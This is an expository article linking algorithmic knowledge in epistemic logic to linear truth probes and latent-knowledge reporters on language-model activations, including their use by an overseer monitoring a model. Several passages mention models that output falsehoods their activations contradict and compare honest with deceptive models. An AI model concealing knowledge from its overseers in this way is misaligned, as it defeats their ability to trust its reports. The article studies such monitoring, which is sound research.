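# Linear probes and latent-knowledge reporters as knowledge algorithms: soundness, completeness and the evidence

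## Computed knowledge and classifiers that read a network's activations

Algorithmic knowledge is a concept in epistemic logic, the part of logic that studies knowledge and belief. An agent has algorithmic knowledge of a statement when a procedure it can run on its own information, called a knowledge algorithm, returns "Yes" for that statement. A linear probe, a tool from machine learning, is a simple classifier that guesses some property of a neural network's input from the numbers the network computes while processing it. Researchers have trained such probes to guess whether a sentence given to a language model is true. These probes have the outward form of a knowledge algorithm, since they take a statement and an internal state and return a verdict. It is harder to determine whether the verdict tracks what the model knows, what is true, or merely something that tends to accompany either.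 Epistemic logic has exact terms for this question.

### Knowledge as truth in every possible situation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the formal study of knowledge began with G. H. von Wright in 1951, and its standard interpretation came from Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. An agent knows a statement φ when φ is true in every world compatible with the agent's information.

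*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) illustrates this with a card game. Two players each take one card from a deck of three, marked A, B and C, and the remaining card stays face down. There are six possible deals. If player 1 holds A, only two deals remain possible, one where player 2 holds B and one where player 2 holds C. Player 1 therefore knows that player 2 holds B or C, which is true in both deals, but does not know that player 2 holds B, even when it is true, because it is true in only one of the two.

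Computer scientists attach the same idea to machines by way of the local state, meaning all the information an agent has at a given moment. Two situations are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same in both. Writing K φ for "the agent knows φ", the definition becomes:

K φ holds in a situation exactly when φ is true in every situation where the agent has the same local state.

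Nobody can know something false in this sense, because the actual situation is always among those compared. Such knowledge also depends on which situations the analyst includes in the model. If the analyst leaves out every deal in which player 2 gets C, a player 1 who holds A "knows" that player 2 holds B, though nothing about player 1 has changed.

This kind of knowledge, usually called implicit knowledge, requires neither a mind nor any computation. The designer of a system ascribes it from outside by comparing local states with facts. Fagin and colleagues are willing to ascribe it to wires and message buffers.

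The main defect of the possible-worlds model of knowledge is logical omniscience. Suppose φ logically implies ψ. Then ψ is true in every world where φ is true, so an agent that knows φ also knows ψ, however long the proof. Tautologies are true in every world, so the agent knows all of them too. By this standard, anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White has a winning strategy. Hintikka noted in 1962 that a person who knows p may fail to see that p entails q, particularly when p and q are complicated.

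In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare four ways around the problem. The first explicitly lists the statements an agent knows. The second requires the agent to be aware of a statement before it can know it. The third lets the agent treat some logically impossible worlds as possible, so even a tautology may be false in one of them. The fourth defines the agent's knowledge by what it can compute.

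### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

The computational answer is due to the computer scientists Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*. They were interested in agents that have to act on what they know, and an agent can hardly act on a consequence that it has never derived. So they split the local state into two parts, an algorithm A and the rest, the local data ℓ. The algorithm takes a statement and the data and returns one of three answers, "Yes", "No" or "?". They then defined a second kind of knowledge, written X:

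X φ holds exactly when A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

Both of the other answers mean that the agent lacks algorithmic knowledge of φ.

Halpern and colleagues make the algorithm an agent uses part of its state. Requiring only that a suitable algorithm exist would be too weak, because one always does. For any statement and any single situation, either a procedure that always returns "Yes" or one that always returns "No" will correctly answer whether the agent knows the statement. The agent could run either, but we would not credit it with being able to tell, because it has no means of picking the right one. Having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it, which is why they fix the agent's algorithm in each state.

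The answer "No" is easy to misread. It means that the agent does not know φ, and leaves open whether φ is false. In the card game, when player 1 holds A, the correct answer for "player 2 holds B" is "No", and the correct answer for "player 2 does not hold B" is "No" as well. If "No" meant "false", the two answers would contradict each other. To find out whether an agent knows that φ is false, one has to ask about the negation of φ. (Halpern and Pucella, in an informal gloss, describe "No" as the answer of an agent who can compute that φ is false, but their formal condition is the original one.)

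Nothing so far obliges the algorithm to be any good. Two further definitions do that. An algorithm A is sound for an agent if, in every situation of the system where the agent uses A, and for every statement φ,

- A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes" implies that K φ holds, and
- A(φ, ℓ) = "No" implies that K φ does not hold.

It is complete if, in all those situations and for all statements, A(φ, ℓ) is either "Yes" or "No".

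A sound algorithm never gives a wrong answer, and a complete one always gives an answer. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound and one that always returns "Yes" is complete. Completeness only requires an answer, so a complete algorithm can be wrong every time. It is unrelated to catching a high share of the true cases, which readers used to statistics might take it to mean.

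It is hard for an algorithm to be both sound and complete, but if it is, X and K coincide. If the algorithm returns "Yes" for φ, then K φ holds by soundness. Conversely, suppose K φ holds. The algorithm cannot return "No", because by soundness that would mean K φ fails, and it cannot return "?", because it is complete, so it must return "Yes". An agent with such an algorithm can therefore compute everything it implicitly knows, which brings back logical omniscience.

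Completeness is far too strong a requirement for most purposes, so Halpern and colleagues relativise it to a set Φ of statements and a set L of local data. An algorithm is complete with respect to (Φ, L) if it returns "Yes" or "No" for every statement in Φ whenever the agent's data belong to L. Soundness can be restricted in the same way. Fagin and colleagues give the example of a group of computers that must reach a common decision although some of them may be faulty. Each machine's program tests for knowledge of just two statements, and only until the machine has decided, so the algorithm needs to be sound and complete only for those two statements in those states.

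Soundness compares an algorithm's answers with K, not with the truth. Suppose player 1 uses an algorithm that returns "Yes" for "player 2 holds B" whenever player 1's own card is A. In the deal where player 2 does hold B, that "Yes" is true but unsound, because player 1 has no information that excludes C. The algorithm receives the same data in the deal where player 2 holds C, so it returns "Yes" there too, and that answer is false. More generally, if an algorithm's answer depends only on the local state, any "Yes" that is true but not known in one situation is matched by a false "Yes" in another that the agent cannot tell apart from it. So if every "Yes" from such an algorithm is true in every situation of the system, then every "Yes" marks implicit knowledge. True answers in only some of the situations do not establish this.

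Without soundness, X is something weaker than knowledge. An algorithm may return "Yes" where K φ fails, and even where φ is false, and Halpern and colleagues say plainly that X as they define it is a notion of belief. They do not regard this as a flaw, since agents make mistakes and a database may answer a query wrongly. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, agrees that one could call it belief and keeps the word "knowledge" only for consistency with earlier work. (Later work also admits algorithms that use randomness and err with some probability.)

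X has no logical laws of its own either. An agent may have algorithmic knowledge of p and of "p implies q" but not of q. An algorithm may even return "Yes" for a statement and "?" for a logically equivalent one. The lack of such laws lets X avoid logical omniscience, but it also means that consistency between answers has to be checked for each algorithm.

Encrypted messages best illustrate the difference between implicit and explicit knowledge. In public-key cryptography, the sender scrambles a text with a function that everyone knows. Someone who holds a secret key, such as the factors of a particular large number, can easily recover the text, but anyone else would need an enormous amount of computation. Suppose two agents receive the same scrambled message and only one has the key. The message and the public function together determine the original text, so the text is the same in every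 situation compatible with what the keyless agent has received. That agent therefore knows the text implicitly, but not explicitly, because it has no workable algorithm that returns "Yes" for the right text. Its implicit knowledge is therefore of no practical use.

Pucella gives a small example of how explicit knowledge grows. An eavesdropper can split messages into their parts and decrypt a message if he has the matching key, but he cannot break encryption any other way. He intercepts an encrypted message, and then its decryption key, which is itself encrypted with a different key. He can derive the message only after he also receives the key needed to decrypt the first key.

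Fagin and colleagues think that when an agent acquires a key, we can describe the change as new data or as a new algorithm. If the agent expected the key and its procedure already has a step for using it, the data have changed. If the agent found the key by chance, it is more natural to say that the algorithm has changed. The analyst chooses where to draw the boundary between the algorithm A and the data ℓ, and that choice will matter for a neural network with a probe attached.

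### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using the network's weights (numbers fixed during training) and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are the network's activations, or hidden states. A language model divides its text into words and pieces of words, called tokens, and computes one such list for every token at every layer. Researchers usually read only a few of these lists. For example, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) by default uses the last layer's list for the last token.

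The term "probe" for a classifier trained on activations comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares such classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison fits because a probe takes a reading without changing the network. For a yes-or-no property, the probe takes the activation vector h and computes the weighted sum z = w·h + b, where w contains one weight for each entry of h and b is a constant. It then converts z to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 3, −2) and b = 0.5, then z = 2 − 3 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, and the output is about 0.18, which counts as a "no" with a cut-off at 0.5. The arithmetic is the same for real activation vectors, which have hundreds or thousands of entries. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations,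 and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies. A direction along which true and false statements separate is called a truth direction.

To train a probe, researchers collect inputs labelled with the right answer, record the network's activations on each, and adjust w and b until the outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. For a linear probe this is a convex problem, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The property a probe detects can be almost anything. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding software vulnerabilities, mentions the number of lines in a piece of code. It also describes the usual practice of placing a probe after each layer to see where the information becomes readable.

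Alain and Bengio trained probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, to predict the category. The error rate was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, falling at nearly every step between. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, later layers cannot contain more information about the category than the image did. The network had made that information readable by putting it into a form that a weighted sum can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion shown both as an ordinary picture and as raw computer code. A person could recognise the lion quickly only from the picture. As with the encrypted message, an activation vector can determine the answer to a question even if no simple procedure can extract it.

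The same paper also contains evidence against the opposite mistake. In an untrained network with random weights, the error of probes classifying handwritten digits fell from 8% on the raw input to 2% further into the network. An accurate probe therefore shows that the answer can be read off the activations, but not that the network has learned it or uses it. A probe with many weights can also memorise its training examples, even when the labels are random, so its accuracy means little until it is tested on new ones.

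Papers on probes often report the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly inverted one gives 0. The AUROC measures only the ranking, but a knowledge algorithm has to answer "Yes" or "No", which requires a cut-off. A probe with an AUROC of 1 can still get half its answers wrong if the cut-off is in the wrong place.

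Some methods use contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in asserting opposite answers to the same question. For the question "Are cats mammals?", Burns and colleagues would write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". A researcher can know that exactly one answer is correct without knowing which. But the texts also end in different words, so a classifier trained to tell them apart may detect the final word instead of whether the answer is true.

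Burns and colleagues wanted to find out what a language model knows, as distinct from what it outputs. A model trained to imitate human writing or to get high ratings from people may output a falsehood even though its activations contain the information that would correct it. This problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, is to extract that information when people cannot check the answer themselves, using a probe or a trained reporter that answers questions about the model's internal state.

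## What a probe must satisfy to count as a knowledge algorithm

Probes and knowledge algorithms come from separate literatures, and nobody appears to have published an account of one in terms of the other. The nearest precedent is *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025), which distinguishes a language model's explicit knowledge from its implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is the questions the model will answer correctly with reasonably high probability, such as how many legs an ant has. Implicit knowledge is every answer that an algorithm could compute from the probabilities the model assigns to text. Perfect chess play counts as implicit knowledge for any model that can tell legal moves from illegal ones, although finding it would take an astronomically long search. The paper borrows these terms from epistemic logic but defines implicit knowledge by what is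 computable instead of by possible worlds. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) discusses several philosophical definitions of knowledge, including justified true belief, alongside S4, a standard epistemic logic. Neither paper treats a probe as a knowledge algorithm, so doing this is a new application of the logic, and the fit is imperfect in several places.

### From a score to three answers

A linear probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, while a knowledge algorithm has to return "Yes", "No" or "?". Two cut-offs can convert the number into one of these answers. For example, if a network's activations have only two entries, a probe might have weights (2, −1) and no constant. For a statement φ that produces the activation (1.2, 0.3), the weighted sum, or logit, is z = 2 × 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.1, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into 0.89. With cut-offs at 0.9 and 0.1, this number falls between them,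 so the answer is "?". With cut-offs at 0.8 and 0.2, the same network and probe give "Yes".

A low score needs more care. Researchers train a truth probe to separate true statements from false ones, so a low score indicates that φ is false. But "No" in the logic means only that the agent does not know φ. A low score therefore has to become a "Yes" to the negation of φ. Since nobody can know both a statement and its negation, each "Yes" also brings a "No" to the opposite statement:

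| Probe's output for φ | Answer to φ | Answer to "not φ" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Yes | No |
| between 0.2 and 0.8 | ? | ? |
| 0.2 or less | No | Yes |

The middle row has "?" because a middling score can have two causes. The network may have no information about φ, in which case "No" to both statements would be correct, or it may have the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. The score alone does not distinguish these cases, though some researchers train probes with a separate "neither" class to tell them apart.

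Setting both cut-offs at 0.5 removes the middle row and makes the algorithm complete. Setting the upper cut-off above 1 and the lower one below 0 makes the algorithm always return "?", so it is sound. Both properties depend on the cut-offs as well as the truth direction, so an AUROC cannot establish either.

### When the statement is part of the state

A knowledge algorithm receives the statement and the agent's data separately. Player 1 in the card game holds the same card whatever anyone asks, so the algorithm can evaluate many statements against the same local state. A truth probe receives only the activation vector, which the network produced by reading the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring whether someone believes a claim from a brain scan taken while they contemplate it. Two different statements put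 the network into two different states, so the probe's answers about them don't apply to the same state.

One way to repair the mismatch is to count the network's own computation as part of the algorithm. The data are then the weights and any earlier context, and the algorithm inserts the statement, runs the network and scores the activation. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, similarly allow knowledge algorithms to query the state of the world while they run, as when a robot uses a sensor to find its distance from a wall. With a network, though, a correct answer may come from computation done during the query. A model that reads "17 × 23 = 391" may compute the product only because the sentence mentions it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person keeps even when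 asleep (such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France), from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. He expects to find dispositional beliefs in a neural network's weights and occurrent ones in its activations. A truth probe reads activations, so at best it detects a judgement that the statement itself prompted.

The other repair keeps the activations as the local state and treats the weights as fixed background. The algorithm is then the probe and its cut-offs, and we ask whether it is sound and complete for φ on the activations that φ produces. Halpern, Moses and Vardi already allow this restriction to a set of statements and a set of data. It is the simpler choice for probes, but it gives up using one state to answer many questions.

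Some probes keep the statement separate from the internal state. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on sequences of Othello moves, then trained probes to decode the board position, such as whether there is a black tile on square e4. The network reads only the moves, so researchers can query one activation about every square. Belinda Li and colleagues did the same with miniature worlds described in text, where a probe had to determine, for example, whether a key was in a chest. Both methods need a separate probe for each statement. Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly removed this limitation by using probes that detect names and countries in a text and another that determines which of them belong together. The output is a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy". All these examples come from artificial domains where the researchers knew the facts. Reporters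 also have the form that the logic requires, because they take a question and an internal state as separate inputs.

### Whose algorithm is it?

An agent has algorithmic knowledge only through an algorithm in its own local state, and a language model does not contain the probe. Researchers fit the probe after the model's training, using labels the model never received, and the probe's output does not affect what the model does next. The model probably has no equivalent algorithm of its own either. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model asked about its beliefs likely does not introspect and decode the relevant activation.

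A model could easily compute a probe's weighted sum, but it does not have the probe as an algorithm unless it can also pick it out from the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues argued this point using two trivial algorithms, one that always returns "Yes" and one that always returns "No". With probes, there are far more than two candidates. If an activation vector has more entries than there are statements in a dataset, some direction will almost always sort those statements correctly, whatever the labels are. The researcher finds the right direction by using the labels, which the model cannot access.

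The procedure a model uses to answer questions is the natural candidate for its own algorithm. If the model answers incorrectly while a probe reads the correct answer from its activations, the model is like the agent who received an encrypted message without the key, since in both cases the information is present but someone else has the means to extract it.

We can take the agent to be the overseer, the person or program monitoring the model. The activations are then its data, and the probe is an algorithm it actually has. In work on security protocols, Halpern and Pucella treat an adversary who intercepts messages as an agent whose knowledge algorithm specifies what it can extract from them. An overseer with a probe is formally an eavesdropper on the model. The quality of the algorithm matters here as much as the data. Halpern and colleagues give the example of two blackjack players who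 differ both in what they remember of earlier rounds and in how well they use it. Two overseers with the same activations but different probes may likewise differ in what they explicitly know.

The overseer, too, has an algorithm only if it knows when to use it. Suppose it has one probe that works on geography and another that works on medicine, but cannot tell which, if either, suits a new question. On that question it is no better off than the agent with the two trivial algorithms. The overseer can therefore lose an algorithm it had on the training data when the distribution shifts, even though the probe is unchanged.

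If the overseer's only data come from the model's activations, then whatever the overseer implicitly knows, the model implicitly knows too. Any two situations in which the model is in the same state also give the overseer the same data, so if φ is true in every situation compatible with the overseer's data, it is also true in every situation compatible with the model's state. A "Yes" from a probe that is sound for such an overseer therefore establishes that the model implicitly knows φ. A "No" does not establish that the model lacks this knowledge, because the overseer may be reading one layer while the information is in another. An overseer who also has a reference book can know things that the model does not.

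### What a trained network implicitly knows

This does not yet define implicit knowledge for a neural network. For player 1, the situations to compare were two deals of the cards. A network's weights depend on its training text and on random choices made during training. The situations compatible with its state are therefore all those in which the same text could have been written, training could have produced the same weights, and the network could have received the same input. The network implicitly knows φ only if φ is true in all of them.

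This demand is severe because text can be false. The same encyclopaedia articles could exist in a world where their writers were mistaken or lying. If the analyst includes such worlds, even "Paris is the capital of France" is not implicitly known. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that anyone who controls a model's training data and prompts can act as Descartes's deceiving demon and give the model terrible beliefs. Strict implicit knowledge of ordinary facts is therefore rare. The analyst can make it more common by excluding worlds where the text is badly misleading, but then the result depends on which worlds are excluded, as it did with the missing deals in the card game.

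Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a theorem about situations that a model cannot tell apart. They define an honest model as one that gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε when one exists, and abstains with probability at least 1 − ε when none does. For example, a model might be asked what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and in world B there is no such researcher. A model whose response depends only on the question behaves identically in both worlds, so to be honest in both it would have to give the correct answer and abstain, each with probability at least 1 − ε. This is impossible when ε is below one half, because the two probabilities would add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1.

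The proof is correct, but it assumes that the model is the same in both worlds. If the study had been published and its text had entered the training data, the weights would probably differ, and the model might answer in world A and abstain in world B. The theorem therefore applies to pairs of worlds in which training produces the same model. In those cases a probe can't distinguish the worlds any better than the model's output can, because the same weights and the same question determine its input. However, soundness is a weaker requirement than honesty as Mason and Anand define it. A probe that returns "?" in both worlds is sound, but a model that abstains in both counts as dishonest in world A, even though it could not have known that an answer existed.

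In mathematics, by contrast, logical omniscience means that every agent implicitly knows every true statement, whatever its local state contains. Even a network with random weights implicitly knows that 17 × 23 = 391. A probe's "Yes" to an arithmetic statement is therefore sound exactly when the statement is true. Since a probe could meet this condition by doing the multiplication itself, its soundness on arithmetic is not evidence about the particular network.

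The same thing happens with any fact that the analyst holds constant. If cats are mammals in every situation the analyst considers, every agent implicitly knows that they are. Attributing implicit knowledge is most informative when the fact varies between inputs and the input determines it. In Othello, for example, the moves determine the position, so a network whose activations preserve the moves implicitly knows where every tile is. Researchers can generate as many games as they like and check whether a probe ever outputs "Yes" for a false statement about the board, which is rarely possible for statements about the wider world.

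### True, encoded or believed

When a probe returns "Yes" to φ, it may be tracking the truth of φ, information about φ in the network's state, or the model's belief that φ. Most disputes over truth probes are about which of these the probe tracks.

A model's beliefs differ from the truth wherever the model is wrong. Suppose a model has a view on each of 100 statements and is mistaken about 10 of them. A perfect detector of its beliefs would match the truth labels on 90 statements, and a perfect detector of truth would match all 100. The truth detector would score higher on an ordinary accuracy test, although it would be a worse guide to what the model believes. Researchers nearly always grade probes against truth labels because they have no labels for belief.

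Information differs from belief because a network can carry information without using it. In an extreme case, Alain and Bengio tested an untrained network and found that its random weights preserved enough information about handwritten digits for a probe to classify them. Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of principle that philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents. Under information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with under suitable conditions, while under use principles, what it represents depends on the processing and behaviour it brings about. Training a probe tests only for information. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. When researchers changed an activation in the Othello network from one that a probe classifies as "black tile on e4" to one that it classifies as "white tile on e4", the network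 made moves suited to a white tile. Chalmers thinks this makes a stronger case that the network has an attitude to the proposition, and does not merely correlate with it.

Soundness in its strictest form concerns the information a network carries. It does not require the network to use that information, so even a perfectly sound probe might provide no evidence of what the network believes.

### Four standards for belief, and some objections

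Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state must meet before it is useful to treat it as a belief. Each is a matter of degree, and the state can fall somewhat short of any of them.

Accuracy requires that what a probe decodes be mostly true on topics where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, rather than monetary policy. But many other properties coincide with truth on settled facts, so a probe tested only on these may be detecting that a statement is easy to verify online, or that most Westerners believe it. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on simple statements without negations,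 and accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences.

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If the score for "Paris is in France" is high, the score for "Paris is not in France" should be low, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get about the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The same method should also work on compound sentences. The logic of algorithmic knowledge doesn't require any of this. One can test for coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a probe shouldn't give both claims a high score. Burns and colleagues built a training method on this idea. But coherence isn't enough, because a probe could also achieve it by tracking what most Westerners believe, which may be quite coherent, or what would be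 true in some other possible world. Good average performance doesn't guarantee coherence either. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that widely used estimates of a model's confidence systematically violate the conditions for coherent belief even when they appear well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the model is right.

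Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This would let an overseer use a probe on questions that nobody can check, so it bears directly on the problem of knowing when to use an algorithm. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the requirement is pragmatic. A model might track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense, but we could do little with those beliefs. They also acknowledge weak evidence that current models don't meet the requirement. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction seems to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities.

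The standard of use requires the model to draw on the state as a belief to determine its output. Suppose a user who wants to stay dry asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. Herrmann and Levinstein think this standard is hard to test in general, because what a model does with a belief depends on what it is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both perform better with true beliefs, but they would give quite different answers.

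Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards using linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data had consistent truth directions across subjects, so narrow training sets may partly explain the failure of uniformity.

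Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet all four standards and still be what philosophers call acceptance rather than belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it, as a lawyer may do with a client's innocence. Like belief, acceptance guides behaviour, covers many subjects and has to be reasonably coherent. But acceptance shifts with what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays stable across contexts. To separate them, one has to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe what the model does, and a dataset of true and false sentences varies neither. Friedman and Duede also doubt that a probe can separate truth from "widely believed by experts", because the two coincide so often. The objection about acceptance deserves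 its own experiments because it predicts that a probe's score will move with the stakes while the evidence stays fixed, which researchers could observe.

A rival approach is to look for belief in behaviour alone, though Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that this could work for language models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. From some of the answers, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number per case, which they interpreted as a degree of belief and used to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of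 the time. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Inferring two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

This is good evidence that strong models act as if they had stable degrees of belief, at least in these settings. However, it does not locate the belief in the activations, and a model that feigned the same opinion on every prompt would also pass. Smolin and Wilder also ask who holds the belief. They let a model reason for a while, then continued it in separate branches, and found that its beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning. It can therefore be useful to ascribe a belief to one running instance with its particular context, which fits with defining the local state in terms of activations. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) examines the separate question of whether the reasons a model gives are connected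 to its behaviour.

Tacit knowledge is another alternative to algorithmic knowledge, besides belief. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies. It lies between storing a rule explicitly, as a database does, and merely behaving in accordance with it. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to a rule about pointy ears and also to one about slitted pupils. It has tacit knowledge of a rule only if the rule describes an internal structure that causes its behaviour. Budding's main evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited a model to associate the Eiffel Tower with Berlin instead of Paris, after which the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Chalmers is more cautious about such edits. After a similar edit placed the tower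 in Rome, a prompt about a tower in Rome did not lead the model back to the Eiffel Tower.

Tacit knowledge is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, and the question of who runs the probe does not arise, because the structure belongs to the model. But tacit knowledge does not produce an answer of "Yes", "No" or "?", so soundness and completeness do not apply to it. Some philosophers also deny that it is knowledge, since a speaker can follow a grammatical rule tacitly without having the concepts needed to state it.

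### Why a forced choice requires an agent that is never ignorant

Many probes have one cut-off and sort every statement into true or false. Read as a knowledge algorithm, such a probe is complete, and whenever it returns "No" to φ it returns "Yes" to "not φ". Suppose it is also sound. In any situation there are then two cases:

- If A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes", soundness gives K φ.
- If A(φ, ℓ) = "No", then A(not φ, ℓ) = "Yes", and soundness gives K(not φ).

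A complete probe never answers "?", so if it is also sound, the agent must know whether φ is true in every situation. A forced-choice probe is therefore unsound in any situation where the agent does not know whether φ is true, even if the probe's answer happens to be correct.

In the card game, when player 1 holds A, player 1 does not know whether player 2 holds B. The correct answer is therefore "No" both to "player 2 holds B" and to its negation. A forced choice has to return "Yes" to one of them, which is unsound either way, and a single score with a single cut-off cannot return "No" to both. Arithmetic is an exception only because nobody is ever ignorant of it in the possible-worlds sense.

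A middle band of "?" makes soundness possible but does not guarantee it, because a linear probe can score a statement outside that band even when the model knows nothing about it. With the earlier weights (2, −1), an unfamiliar statement might produce the activation (3, 1). Its logit is then 5 and its score 0.99, which is a "Yes" at either pair of cut-offs. Training does not penalise such scores if the training set contains only settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest adding claims on which a model could not reasonably have a full belief, such as the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. If a probe confidently returns "Yes" or "No" to that claim, it is detecting something other than knowledge.

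## What a probe's error rates say about a single answer

A sound probe never returns a wrong "Yes", but real probes make mistakes. A probe that is right 95% of the time is still useful, and we need a weaker notion than soundness to explain how. Halpern and Pucella provide one in their theory of knowledge algorithms that err with some probability. They ask what an agent learns from a "Yes" when the algorithm sometimes returns "Yes" for a false statement.

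### Algorithms that err

Suppose Bob knows that a coin is either fair or double-headed, but he can't examine it. To test the statement "the coin is double-headed", his algorithm tosses the coin once and returns "Yes" on heads and "No" on tails. It always returns "Yes" if the coin is double-headed, and does so half the time if the coin is fair.

Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm (α, β)-reliable for φ if

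- it returns "Yes" with probability at least α in every situation where φ is true, and
- it returns "Yes" with probability at most β in every situation where φ is false.

Bob's algorithm is (1, 1/2)-reliable. So is Rabin's test for whether a number is prime, which picks a smaller number at random and does a calculation with it. If the number being tested is prime, the test always returns "Yes". If it is not, at least half of the possible picks reveal this, so the test returns "Yes" at most half the time.

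Bob would like to know the probability that the coin is double-headed, given a "Yes". He can't work this out without a prior probability, meaning the probability he gave the hypothesis before the toss. But he can measure how strongly the answer favours one hypothesis over the other. The weight of evidence that an observation gives to φ is

w = P(observation if φ is true) / [P(observation if φ is true) + P(observation if φ is false)].

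A "Yes" gives the hypothesis that the coin is double-headed a weight of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, and a "No" gives it a weight of 0. Two heads in a row raise the weight to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5. A weight of 1/2 favours neither hypothesis.

Sometimes one hypothesis covers several situations with different probabilities. Halpern and Pucella describe a robot whose sensor reports its distance from a wall. The reading is exact half the time, one unit too low a quarter of the time, and one unit too high a quarter of the time. Asked whether the wall is at most 10 units away, the robot's algorithm returns "Yes" if the reading is 10 or less:

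| Actual distance | Is the statement true? | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | Yes | 1 |
| 10 | Yes | 3/4 |
| 11 | No | 1/4 |
| 12 or more | No | 0 |

Each hypothesis now has a set of probabilities, so a "Yes" has a range of weights. Pairing 9 with 11 gives 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5, pairing 10 with 11 gives 3/4, and any pair that includes 12 gives 1. The lowest, 3/4, is the lower weight of evidence, which the robot can rely on whatever the distance is.

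The general result follows from the same reasoning. The fraction x/(x + y) is smallest when x is as small as possible and y is as large as possible. Reliability limits x to at least α and y to at most β. So for an algorithm that always answers "Yes" or "No":

- a "Yes" gives φ a weight of at least α/(α + β), and
- any other answer gives φ a weight of at most (1 − α)/(2 − (α + β)).

The first bound requires that α and β are not both 0 and that the agent does not already know that φ is false. The second requires that α and β are not both 1 and that the agent does not already know that φ is true. The robot's algorithm is (3/4, 1/4)-reliable, and the first formula gives 3/4 again.

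None of this connects the answers to φ with the answers to "not φ", so an algorithm could be excellent on one and useless on the other. Halpern and Pucella therefore define two ways an algorithm can respect negation. It weakly respects negation if it swaps "Yes" and "No" when φ is negated and keeps "?" as it is. It strongly respects negation if it answers "No" to "not φ" when it answers "Yes" to φ, and answers "Yes" to "not φ" otherwise. The two definitions coincide for an algorithm that never returns "?". If such an algorithm respects negation and is (α, β)-reliable for φ, it is (1 − β, 1 − α)-reliable for "not φ".

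A probe weakly respects negation if a single score for φ determines the answers for both φ and its negation, as in the earlier table of cut-offs. If the network processes the negated sentence instead, it produces a new activation and a new score, so the two answers may be inconsistent. Levinstein and Herrmann's results on negated sentences show that they often are.

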